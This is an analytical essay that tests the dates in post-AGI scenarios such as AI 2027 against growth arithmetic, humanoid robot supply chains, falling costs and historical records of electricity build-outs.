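# Testing post-AGI scenarios against physical limits and construction speeds

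## What the tests compare, and the arithmetic they use

A post-AGI scenario describes, with dates, how the world might change once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. Probably the best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that tried to make it "as concrete and quantitative as possible". In one of its two endings, AI is far better than the best human experts by December 2027, and production reaches a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. Most diseases have cures in 2029, and by 2035 trillions of tons of planetary material have become rings of satellites around the Sun.

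A reader can test dates like these without taking a view on the story around them, by turning each date into an interval. *AI 2027* leaves about twelve months between superhuman AI and the million robots a month, and a little over seven years between superhuman AI and the satellites. If the AI arrives in 2031 instead, the robots move to 2032 and the interval is still twelve months. Whether the interval is long enough is a separate question from whether the scenario is right about AI. The same check applies to the AI Futures Project's second scenario, *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation to governments and not a forecast, because nobody can follow a plan that needs factories sooner than builders can finish them.

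*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, argues for this kind of work because people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how hard particular technologies are to build. Its procedure is to define the technology concretely, fix some assumptions about the AI (how many copies, how fast, what machines they control), and then estimate the time or resources needed. Since nobody can model a mind much smarter than any human one, the paper looks for a lower bound on what AI could do. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build the technology in a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. A negative result doesn't carry over in the same way, because smarter AIs might succeed where expert-level ones could not. The question is then which limits extra intelligence can overcome.

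### Growth rates and doublings

Most of the claims concern quantities that compound, because robots and factories can make more robots and factories. A quantity with a continuous growth rate of g per year multiplies by e^(gt) in t years. It doubles when e^(gt) = 2, so its doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.693/g. A rate of 0.7 per year means doubling in about one year. This g differs from the annual percentage growth given in news reports. An economy that grows 70% in a year has g = ln 1.7 ≈ 0.53, so it takes about 1.3 years to double.

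The conversion matters because authors state their speeds in different forms. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, call growth "explosive" when world output rises more than 30% in a year. In *AI 2040*, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), GDP is growing by about 85% a year in 2032–33, while governments hold robot and computing production to fourfold growth a year, a term of the deal that *Plan A by AI 2040* sets out. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a fully automated economy would double its physical output roughly every year. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) has robots eventually doubling in days or weeks. On one scale:

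| Speed as stated | Size after one year | Growth rate g, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| World economy now, doubling every 20 years or so | ×1.035 | 0.035 | 20 years |
| 30% a year | ×1.3 | 0.26 | 2.6 years |
| 85% a year | ×1.85 | 0.62 | 13.5 months |
| Doubling every year | ×2 | 0.69 | 12 months |
| Fourfold every year | ×4 | 1.39 | 6 months |
| Doubling every four weeks | about ×8,000 | 9.0 | 4 weeks |

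The other calculation gives the number of doublings between two sizes, which is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. A tenfold rise needs log₂ 10 = 3.3 doublings. Binder estimates that bringing everyone in the world to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At one doubling a year, a tenfold rise takes a bit over three years. If the economy reinvests only half its output, Binder's doubling time lengthens to 20 months and the rise takes five and a half years. At the world economy's present pace, it takes 66 years.

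The time needed to reach a target grows with the logarithm of the target's size, so a hundredfold rise takes only twice as long as a tenfold one. If the doubling time is twice as long as assumed, the wait also doubles. Most of the disagreement about these scenarios amounts to disagreement about doubling times.

### The time before anything doubles

Growth compounds only once new capacity is working, so the tests need some terms from construction. The build rate is the capacity that builders add per year, either in absolute terms or as a share of what already exists. The absolute rate can rise steeply even in a scenario that sounds gradual. Binder expects electricity generation after AGI to double in about four years and then again in another two. If today's system is 1 unit, builders add 1 unit over the first four years and 2 over the next two, so the average build rate rises from a quarter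 of today's system per year to all of it per year.

Lead time is the whole wait from order to working equipment, including permits and queues. Build time is the part in which people or machines do physical work. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a study of how fast an automated economy could grow, counts 168 days to build Tesla's car factory in Shanghai. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, count eight months from groundbreaking to the first trial cars. Neither figure includes the wait for land and permits. Denain and Rivière estimate that equivalent projects outside China typically take two years or more.

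The time a claim needs is roughly the first lead time plus the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time. Suppose a scenario has some output rising tenfold in three years, but nothing grows until the first new factory opens after nine months, and output then doubles every year. A tenfold rise takes about 3.3 doublings, so the total is 0.75 + 3.3, or about four years, which is a year longer than the scenario allows. Meeting the three-year date would require a doubling time of about eight months and a reason to think that rate is achievable.

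### Five kinds of constraint

Whether such a miss rules out the scenario depends on what causes it. The cases involve five kinds of constraint, listed here from firmest to softest.

1. Laws of physics. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that gunpowder exhaust leaves a rocket too slowly to get it into space, and better management does not speed up the exhaust.
2. Finite materials. With present production methods, building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves.
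3. Process-time floors, meaning the shortest time a physical, chemical or biological step can take however well people or AIs manage it. A trial that measures five-year survival takes five years.
4. The fastest build rates on record. Current best practice for a large factory is about six months of construction.
5. Institutional delay. Even in *AI 2027*, with superhuman AI advising the government, new medicines still pass through the US drug regulator "excruciatingly" slowly.

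The order is a rule of thumb, and the categories overlap. Running out of a material, such as oil, usually slows growth rather than stopping it, because producers switch to substitutes. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the maximum growth rate at 0.79 per year for an economy that uses fossil fuels and runs its plants around the clock, before any allowance for depletion or construction delays. Running everything on solar power and batteries instead, at the costs projected for 2030, lowers the rate to 0.45 and lengthens the doubling time from ten and a half months to eighteen and a half. That delay is serious for a scenario with tight dates but minor if the dates are loose.

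A process-time floor likewise applies only to a particular process. For example, doctors can avoid waiting the five years if they accept an earlier sign of success, such as a shrinking tumour, but they then have to trust that the sign predicts the later result.

Institutional delay ranks lowest because a government can decide to remove much of it. The AI Futures Project assumes that in 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI does the central planning and officials waive the red tape. A sceptic may well doubt that they would, but that is an objection about politics, and slow permitting is not evidence that the factories are physically impossible.

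Any kind of constraint is useful only with a number attached. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth and found that many named a physical limit or a scarce input without saying how much growth it still allowed. Land, energy and regulation may each slow an automated economy, but a limit that takes effect only after the economy has doubled ten times is not an objection to the claim that it will double three times.

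### What a record is evidence of

Records are the hardest of the five to interpret. A past build rate depends not only on what builders were able to do, but also on how much people wanted the product and how hard the builders tried. Denain and Rivière estimate that on recent trends the production of robotic arms doubles only about every eight years. That rate comes from a mature market with steady customers, so it is very weak evidence of how fast manufacturers could go if every employer on Earth placed an order.

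The Second World War better illustrates what happens when demand jumps. By Denain and Rivière's figures, US fighter production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the shock and 2.8-fold a year after it. Synthetic rubber went from no growth to 4.65-fold a year, a doubling time of about five and a half months. War production fell sharply once demand went away, even though the know-how remained, so the low figures before and after were far too low as a measure of capacity.

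Binder makes a similar point about whole economies. People today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. More investment would gain them little, because extra factories would have no workers. On this account, rich countries grow slowly partly because labour is scarce, and AGI removes that scarcity by assumption.

Climate modellers have already debated whether past installation rates limit future ones. Gambhir (2015) noted in a presentation to a modelling conference that no energy technology had been installed at more than several tens of gigawatts a year, but cited solar power as a sign that determined policy could bring very rapid growth. A decade later, installers were adding several hundred gigawatts of solar panels a year. Under the *Feasibility Concern* criteria of IAMC, the modellers' consortium, a scenario that exceeds market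 forecasts or general growth expectations now gets a warning flag, with the note that exceeding them is "not strictly impossible".

A scenario that beats the historical record needs an explanation, such as greater demand, greater effort or a new method, and that explanation has to account for how the slow step would speed up. Records can also overstate how fast robot makers could build, because wartime governments could commandeer entire industries and robot makers cannot. Even with massive public funding, American synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry. Denain and Rivière decline to call their wartime cases either optimistic or pessimistic as a guide to robots, which seems right.

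### Passing and failing

A claim fails the test when a step it needs cannot fit into the interval. Either the date is too early, or the scenario depends on an unstated assumption, such as a new way of making chips or a government that suspends its own planning law. Failure refutes only the date, since the same factories may still open five years later.

A scenario that passes the tests is feasible, assuming the AI exists, but it may not be probable. *The feasibility of climate action* (Jewell and Cherp, 2023) separates "plausible", "feasible" and "probable", which people often confuse, with the example of Anna, who is standing beside a lake. Crossing the lake is plausible if she gets a boat and learns to sail. It is feasible if she has a boat and is learning to sail. It is probable that she will cross soon if she can sail the boat and needs something on the far shore. Scenarios that pass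 are feasible in roughly this sense, but passing doesn't show whether anyone will want the result, pay for it or permit it. Tsiolkovsky's calculation, for example, was correct, but it took another 41 years for a rocket to reach space.

Rejecting a date also takes less evidence than passing it. If making a million robots a month requires factories, motors, gearboxes, batteries and electricity, then all of them have to be ready in time, and a surplus of batteries can't make up for a shortage of gearboxes. One firm failure is therefore enough to reject the date, but passing it requires evidence that every step can be done in time, including any the tester forgot.

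"Firm" here means that the step is necessary, with no other route around it, and that no amount of effort can shift the limit. Physical laws and true minimum process times are limits of this kind. If the scenario only has to break a record or get past a slow regulator, the result is a condition on the date, for example that it holds only if builders work three times faster than anyone has before. For the same reason, it is useful to give the scenario generous numbers. Failing with those numbers is strong evidence against a date, while passing is only weak evidence for it.

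### The ten cases

The cases run roughly from modest to extravagant. They begin with the AI Futures Project's million robots a month by the end of 2028, Binder's two doublings of electricity generation in six years, and the chips in *Plan A by AI 2040*, which has a 2032 ceiling equivalent to 5 billion Nvidia H100 processors for the United States alone. Next come factories that robot crews finish in three to six months, a speed *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats as plausible, and the whole chain of construction behind 85% growth by 2032–33. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. Two cases concern speed alone: Binder's economy that doubles every year, and Forethought's robots that double in days or weeks. Another continues yearly doubling until waste heat limits it, first on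 Earth and then in orbit. The last is the ring of satellites around the Sun by 2035, which leads to the proposal in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) to take the planet Mercury apart for material.

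## Making robots by the million

In the racing ending of *AI 2027*, the leading AI company presses on despite warnings about its own system. A year after the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that beats the best humans at every cognitive task, the American and Chinese special economic zones are "producing a million new robots per month". The AI Futures Project adds that the zones' economy would double in "about a year" if they had to supply themselves, and that it doubles faster because they can buy from everyone else. In the other ending, planners project a million robots a month by the middle of 2028. The racing ending's date, the end of 2028, allows more time, so it is the one to test.

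In the scenario, most of the first robots come from converted factories. The conversion is modeled on the Second World War, when car makers switched to making planes and tanks, but in the scenario superintelligent AI instructs every worker through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the scenario's rough guess, conversion goes about five times faster than it did in the war. American plants build around a million cars a month, so if a converted plant made one robot for each car it used to make, the scenario would need factory capacity equal to the whole American car industry, or a little over an eighth of the world's.

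Whether a million a month is a lot depends on what counts as a robot. Denain and Rivière estimate production in 2025 as follows (the monthly figures are simply a twelfth of theirs):

| Type | Made in 2025 | Per month | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1,300 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 6,800 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 48,000 | about 8 years |
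| Drones | 16 million | 1.3 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 2.8 million | 3.5 years |

The robots in this scenario are machines that can do factory and construction work, including humanoids, self-driving vehicles and specialised assembly equipment. They don't include robot vacuum cleaners, which would already put the world well past the target. Humanoids are the hardest test because they start from the smallest base. If simpler machines made up half of the million, that would save only one doubling in the number of humanoids.

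### Humanoid output in late 2026

The six-month doubling time for humanoids comes from a tiny base, and growing from hundreds to thousands is much easier than growing from hundreds of thousands to a million. More recent counts suggest growth is still fast but a little slower. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 and projected over 50,000 for the year, about three times its 2025 figure, which implies a doubling time of roughly seven months. Its third-quarter count, reported in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), was a little over 16,000, or about 5,300 a month. Reaching a million a month, nearly 190 times as many, by the end of 2028 would take seven and a half doublings at less than four months each.

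Nobody knows the starting point precisely. For humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026, GDN Online gives a count of 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, while Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) gives a count of nearly 25,000 from the consultancy IDC. The head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone above 40,000, according to 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. These sources probably define "humanoid" differently. The twofold disagreement amounts to only one doubling out of seven or eight.

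Tesla has announced the largest plans. Its new factory in Texas is eventually meant to make 10 million robots a year, which would be most of the scenario's figure. Builders started at the end of March 2026 and had most of the main steel frame up by September, according to Zhou (2026), in *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up*. Actual output is much smaller. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, reported that Tesla was building several hundred a week, that the hands kept breaking and that suppliers could not keep up. Even 500 a week would be only 26,000 a year. In October Tesla described production at its Fremont plant in California as an "Early Ramp" and gave no output target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026).

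Chinese firms are ahead for now. AgiBot, the market leader, had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). UBTECH raised its forecast for 2026 shipments of its main industrial line from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000.

Market forecasts are far below the scenario's numbers. IDC (2026) predicts a little over 510,000 shipments by 2030, and the research firm Omdia, quoted by Fortune (2026), thinks annual shipments could pass a million in the early 2030s. But these forecasts are for an ordinary market, and a robot that could replace a factory worker would face a very different one. More than 60% of the humanoids in Counterpoint Research's half-year count went to entertainment, performance, research and data collection, and only 13% went to manufacturing.

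### What sudden demand has done before

To estimate how much faster robot makers could scale up production, Denain and Rivière look at six cases in which war suddenly raised demand for a complex product. For each case, they compare the factor by which annual production grew each year before and after the shock. Dividing the second factor by the first gives the acceleration in the last column.

| Case | Before, per year | After, per year | Acceleration |
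|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | ×1.25 | ×2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | ×2.57 | ×4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | ×1.32 | ×1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | ×1.0 | ×4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small video-piloted drones, Ukraine war | ×1.11 | ×1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | ×1.0 | ×1.7 | 1.7 |

They take an acceleration factor of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases they consider most comparable. Quadruped production, for example, doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 and 2.2 gives growth of 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold a year, or doubling times of about seven and five months.

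For humanoids, they assume that growth slows to a nine-month doubling time by the end of 2027, when the world is making 200,000 a year. A demand shock then arrives, at the same time as superintelligence in *AI 2027*. The shock raises growth from 2.5-fold a year (a nine-month doubling time) to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. At the end of 2028, production would be 0.7 to 1.1 million a year.

In the scenario, production is 12 million humanoids a year on that date, sixty times the starting figure. Doubling the starting figure to 400,000 would still give at most 2.2 million, and using the rubber industry's acceleration instead, the highest of the six, would give 2.3 million. At the wartime rates, humanoid makers would reach 12 million a year between the spring of 2030 and early 2031.

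Growth multiples from a small base may understate what a determined government could do by converting car plants, because a converted plant adds its capacity in one step, however few robots the industry made the year before. It helps to look at the factories and parts directly.

### Factories are the easier half

Floor space is not much of an obstacle. Denain and Rivière base their estimate on RoboFab, a plant where the American firm Agility builds humanoids. If it reaches 60% of its target, it will make about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, close to the 0.1 vehicles per square foot of a car factory. At that density, making 12 million humanoids a year would take about 130 million square feet, or about 24 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Fewer than 50,000 people could build these plants and perhaps 50,000 to 140,000 could run them, far fewer workers than governments moved in wartime.

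Time is a tighter constraint. Building a new plant in China takes six to nine months if money is unlimited, and refitting an American car plant takes six to ten. Ford needed eight to ten months to convert a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles. If every conversion began on the day superintelligence arrived, the factories could open within the year, leaving two to six months to reach full output. That is barely possible, and the factories would also need parts.

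### Gears are the harder half

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, while a robot's knee has to move slowly and lift a heavy leg. A reducer is a set of gears between the motor and the joint that trades speed for force. A humanoid usually has 20 to 40 reducers. The joints need high-precision ones, and the world's factories don't make very many.

Planetary reducers bear the load in joints such as the thigh, and suppliers make about 3 million of them a year. Each humanoid in Denain and Rivière's fairly simple reference design uses six, so that supply is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year. The limit is the same for cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, because suppliers make 2 million a year and each robot uses four. Both figures assume that no reducers go to other customers.

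Other parts run short at higher volumes. The ceilings below are Denain and Rivière's, and the last column shows how much world supply would have to increase to make 12 million humanoids a year.

| Component | Humanoids a year from present supply | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24-fold |
| Strain wave reducers (wrists, fingers) | 1 million | 12-fold |
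| Torque sensors, high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 10-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 8-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 3-fold |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.6-fold |

The world already makes enough cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring for many times more robots than the scenario requires. The figures for screws, sensors and motors are probably too low, because their makers publish little. But the scenario needs all of these industries to expand at once, and the gears must be made before the robots, so gear makers would have rather less than twelve months.

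None of these obstacles is a physical limit. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, rather than the nanometres of computer chips, and don't require a clean room. Chinese firms are already expanding quickly at low margins. Denain and Rivière consider a fourfold increase by 2030 a reasonable minimum under existing plans, and think a 10-fold to 30-fold increase is plausible after a demand shock. The scenario's 24-fold increase is within that range, but they allow three years for it.

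A better design could also need fewer gears. Simple grippers are enough for a lot of warehouse work, and better software has often made up for crude hardware. But the trend so far is toward more gears. Tesla's current robot has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied it, the number of gear reducers per robot could triple.

Taking both factories and parts into account, Denain and Rivière give three ranges for annual humanoid production at the end of 2030, three years after the shock. They consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible if gear makers expand aggressively. More than 15 million would need things to go unusually well. The scenario reaches 12 million two years earlier, which is above their plausible range even for 2030. In their account, manufacturers spend much of 2028 building capacity and make few extra robots.

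### Falling costs

Cost is a weaker objection to making robots by the million than it seems. Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described in 1936, holds that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of the total number ever made. If each doubling cuts the cost by a fraction r, n doublings multiply it by (1 − r)ⁿ.

The writer Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from a humanoid that costs $100,000 and takes r to be 20%, the figure for solar panels. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, and 0.8¹⁰ is 0.107, so the cost falls to about $10,000. Todd uses annual production rather than the cumulative total used in the law, but the two rise in proportion under steady exponential growth. Estimates of r for other industries run from 5% to 40%, which would put the final cost anywhere from $60,000 to $600.

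At $10,000, a robot that works around the clock for three years costs about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance might double that, and electricity adds 3 cents. Running the AI could cost $10 an hour at first, but Todd expects this to become negligible within six years. The total would then be less than a dollar an hour, and Todd thinks buyers might want a billion robots a year at that price.

The scenario is probably right that money would not be the problem. A 20% learning rate implies a price of about $12,000 per robot after a 750-fold increase in production over 2025. Twelve million robots a year would then cost some $140 billion, and in the scenario investors are putting trillions into the zones by that point. But Wright's law relates cost to the number of doublings in production and does not specify how long each doubling takes.

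Todd estimates the dates from car production. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg of machinery. If half of that capacity by weight could go into 80 kg robots, factories could make nearly a billion a year, perhaps in under five years. By floor space, using the densities above, the same factories would make only about 80 million humanoids. The lower figure seems more realistic because the time needed to build a robot depends on its joints rather than its weight. One of Todd's readers objects that machines with this many precise joints need individual testing and calibration, which cars largely don't. The same reader thinks scaling up would take 20 years because such machines are still hand-built in laboratories, but one company has already made 20,000.

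Without car factories, Todd's numbers look quite different. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes 17 years if production doubles annually.

### If AI runs the build-up

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers do everything, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence directs the work, so a defender of that scenario could reasonably say that Denain and Rivière tested a different one.

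The omission of robot labour does not matter much for the end of 2027, when only a few hundred thousand humanoids would exist, most of them built for shows and laboratories. The build-up also needs fewer than 200,000 people, who are available. Robots that build robots become important later, when there are millions of them and human labour has run short.

An AI that tracks every supplier, redesigns parts around shortages and talks each worker through each task would avoid many of the delays of a normal factory launch. At wartime growth rates, building up to 12 million robots a year takes between two and a half and three and a quarter years. The scenario allows one year, so the AI would have to make the build-up about three times faster. The scenario guesses a fivefold speedup, which would be enough to meet the date and is within Todd's guess of 2 to 10 times for superintelligence.

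Both numbers are guesses, however, and the speed-up has to reach the makers of gears, screws and sensors as well as the robot factories. Judging by what industries have done before, the date is too early. It is plausible only if AI can compress about three years of work into one along the entire supply chain. Otherwise, 2030 or 2031 is a better estimate for reaching a million humanoids a month.

One reply to Todd goes much further and predicts production of a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence. In this account, the AI studies two decades of data from car, rocket and robot companies, takes a week to plan how to refit existing factories, and has them making about a million robots a year six months later. That first step is aggressive but not absurd, because it needs only twice the present supply of planetary reducers. Going from a million to a billion in the remaining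 six months would require production to double every 18 days and the supply of reducers to reach 2,000 times its present level.

The reply's main evidence is that SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, which suggests that management matters a lot. It surely does, but a single fast company can outbid others for scarce parts, which an entire industry can't do. The reply describes its figures as wild guesses and allows for new technology such as nanobots. Without some account of how such technology would replace the gears, it is hard to give the billion figure much weight.

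The scenario's second claim, that the robot economy then doubles in about a year, is less demanding for robot production. American output of fighter planes, tanks and synthetic rubber grew faster than that during the Second World War, though output in the other three wartime cases did not. Humanoid production would also grow faster at Denain and Rivière's accelerated rates. It is less clear whether an entire economy could grow that fast, because robots are only a small share of the capital it would need. The AI Futures Project points out that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. However, those cars contain steel, glass and electronics from other factories, and the car factory's weight does not include the mills and mines that supply it.

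### If the robots keep breaking

A sceptic can also argue that Denain and Rivière are too optimistic, because they start with a working robot. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between the first prototype with all the relevant human abilities and 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. *AI 2027* is much faster. If production reached a million a month at the end of 2028 and then doubled every year, factories would have made 100 million robots by the autumn of 2031, less than four years after superintelligence.

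Lee's example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch along pavements. Six years before the discussion, the robots seemed to work well, and Lee expected to see them everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, probably because of reliability, repair costs and thin profits. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks poor software is a bigger obstacle for humanoids than poor bodies. If so, AGI would remove most of the problem. The growth of a low-margin delivery firm is also weak evidence of how fast a government-backed programme with unlimited demand could expand.

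Repair is the stronger part of Lee's case. Lee agrees that manufacturing costs fall fairly predictably once makers have a good design, but argues that nobody can say how long it will take to stop an elbow motor from failing after a week. The number of robots in service depends on how many the factories make and how long they last. At a million a month, robots that last three years would build up to 36 million in service. If they lasted a week and nobody could repair them, there would never be more than about 230,000. Lee adds that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most tasks, perhaps with bigger knobs on the machines they operate, so a maker in a hurry would do better to improve reliability than dexterity.

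## Electricity for AI against the fastest power build-outs on record

Millions of humanoid robots would not need much electricity. Todd's figure of 3 cents an hour implies that each robot draws 0.3 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so 36 million would use about 11 gigawatts (GW). AI data centres already need more. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that they had about 30 GW of capacity worldwide at the end of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Forecasters expect that figure to rise steeply by 2030, even without AGI. Binder expects that after AGI, total electricity generation would double in about four years, mainly to run factories.

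### What the forecasts for 2030 require

Some forecasts give energy, in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, and others give power, in gigawatts. One gigawatt sustained for a year is 8.76 TWh.

The most detailed American forecast is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). It projects that US data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh, up from 192 TWh in 2024. Their share of the country's electricity would rise from 4.7% to 11.8%. The forecast multiplies the number of servers and AI chips that makers have shipped or expect to ship by the power each draws, then adds cooling and other overheads. The largest uncertainty is how heavily the chips are used when processing users' requests and how much power they draw while idle.

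An extra 457 TWh over six years is 76 TWh a year, or 8.7 GW of average power added each year. Smith and colleagues also give a figure for grid connections, which is twice as large at 17.4 GW a year. Operators use only about half of the connection capacity they request because they keep a lot in reserve for faults and maintenance.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres worldwide to use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025, according to its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Its newest outlook raises the 2030 figure to about 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The two forecasts imply adding 11 to 12 GW of average power demand a year. McKinsey's *Data center demands* projects that data centre capacity will rise from 82 GW in 2025 to 219 GW in 2030, or by 27 GW a year.

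Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, calculates that AI data centres in the United States could demand 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues. The world had 30 GW of AI data centres at the end of 2025, so the United States would have to add between 14 and 20 GW a year, depending on its share of the 30.

These forecasts aren't very consistent. The Berkeley figure for the United States is about two-thirds of the IEA's figure for the world. *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (孙, 2026) reports an industry forecast of 774 TWh for China. Together, the American and Chinese forecasts exceed the IEA's world total by more than 40%.

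The IEA's forecast is lower partly because it allows for shortages. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and chip packaging as bottlenecks that limit the forecast. Smith and colleagues leave changes in supply chains and grid power out of their model. Their forecast is the better one to test, because the IEA's already includes a judgment about how fast suppliers can build.

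These forecasts also go out of date quickly. An earlier study by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute forecast that American AI capacity would pass 50 GW by 2030, half of Ostrovsky's figure (T&D World, *EPRI, Epoch AI Joint Report Forecasts Surging Power Demand*). The research firm BloombergNEF raised its 2035 forecast for American data centres from 106 to 194 GW in seven months (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*).

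### The record, in four units

The table compares the Berkeley forecast and the four-year doubling with some of the fastest past expansions. The historical figures are rounded, but small errors in them would not change the comparisons.

| Expansion | Capacity added, GW a year | Average output added, GW a year | Share of total generation, per year | Output added per person, kWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
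| United States, all sources, 1960–70 | 17 | 8.9 | 7% | 400 |
| France, nuclear, 1980–85 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 11% | 600 |
| China, mostly coal, 2002–07 | 72 | 37 | 13% | 250 |
| United States, gas, 2000–05 | 33 | 3.7 | 0.8% | 110 |
| China, solar only, 2022–24 | 250 | 23 | 2.2% | 150 |
| China, all sources, 2022–24 | 390 | 71 | 6.5% | 440 |
| *Forecast: US data centres, 2024–30* | 17 (grid connections) | 8.7 | 1.6% | 220 |
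| *Claim: all US electricity doubles in four years* | about 310 | 117 | 17% | 3,000 |

Capacity is what a plant can produce at full power. Average output is capacity multiplied by the capacity factor, the fraction of full power that the plant delivers over a year. The capacity factor is roughly three-quarters for French reactors and about a seventh for Chinese solar panels, which produce less because of night, cloud and winter. The table's average output figures are based on the actual rise in annual generation, so panels installed in December hardly count until the following year.

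The share column gives the yearly rise in output divided by the country's average total generation over the period. Where a row covers all sources, this is close to the growth rate g, so a share of 17% corresponds to doubling in about four years.

The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Between 2000 and 2005, American companies increased the country's gas-fired capacity by about 163 GW. France added 23 GW of nuclear capacity between 1980 and 1985, so by capacity the Americans built seven times as fast. But annual output rose by 160 TWh from American gas plants and 163 TWh from French reactors, so by output the two programmes were about equal. Because France had a much smaller population and power system, its programme was about thirteen times as fast as the American one relative to total generation, and more than five times as fast per person.

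The American gas plants could have produced far more electricity than they did. Many stood idle for much of the year because gas became expensive and companies had built more plants than customers needed. The 33 GW a year figure is the right one for how many turbines a country can install. The output figure is a better guide to how much extra electricity people used.

China's recent additions are less impressive in output than in capacity. According to the analyst Caroline Wang, quoted in Delaware Valley Journal, China connected 429 GW in 2024, ten times as much as the United States, and 83% of it was wind and solar. In 2025 China added more than 300 GW of solar. But its power system grew fastest in relative terms two decades earlier, when the country was building coal plants and doubled its generation in five years.

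Share of generation is probably the fairest unit for comparing countries of different sizes, since a large economy has more welders, cranes and steel as well as more customers. But it makes growth look faster in countries that start with little electricity, such as China, which in 2002 generated about 1,300 kWh per person, roughly a ninth of what Americans use now. Output per person makes growth look faster in small, rich countries. The United Arab Emirates used foreign engineers and designs to start four reactors between 2020 and 2024, adding about 1,000 kWh per person a year, well above France's rate.

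### Why early growth is a poor guide

New technologies usually start with high percentage growth, so extending their early growth rates into the future can be misleading. In an example from the World Resources Institute, the combined share of wind and solar in world electricity grew by 15% a year from 2015 to 2020. At that pace, the two would supply all of the world's electricity before 2040.

It is easy to make the same mistake with AI power demand. If demand doubled every year from 30 GW at the end of 2025, it would reach 960 GW at the end of 2030. The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, an average of about 3,300 GW. AI would therefore need nearly 30% as much power as the whole world used in 2025, whereas the IEA's central projection is that all data centres will account for about 3% of world electricity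 demand in 2030.

Most technologies follow an S-curve. A common version is the logistic curve, in which a technology's share of supply S approaches a ceiling L:

S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

The share S rises each year by kS(1 − S/L). While S is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential at rate k. The yearly rise peaks at kL/4 at time t₀, when S reaches half the ceiling L. After that, the share still grows, but by less each year.

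If the ceiling is 40% of supply and k is 0.3, the technology gains about 0.6 percentage points a year at a 2% share, which is growth of 28%. At a 20% share, it gains 3 points a year, its maximum, but percentage growth has fallen to 15%. At 36%, it gains only about 1 point. Percentage growth therefore slows from the start, even though the annual gain in points rises until the technology reaches half its ceiling.

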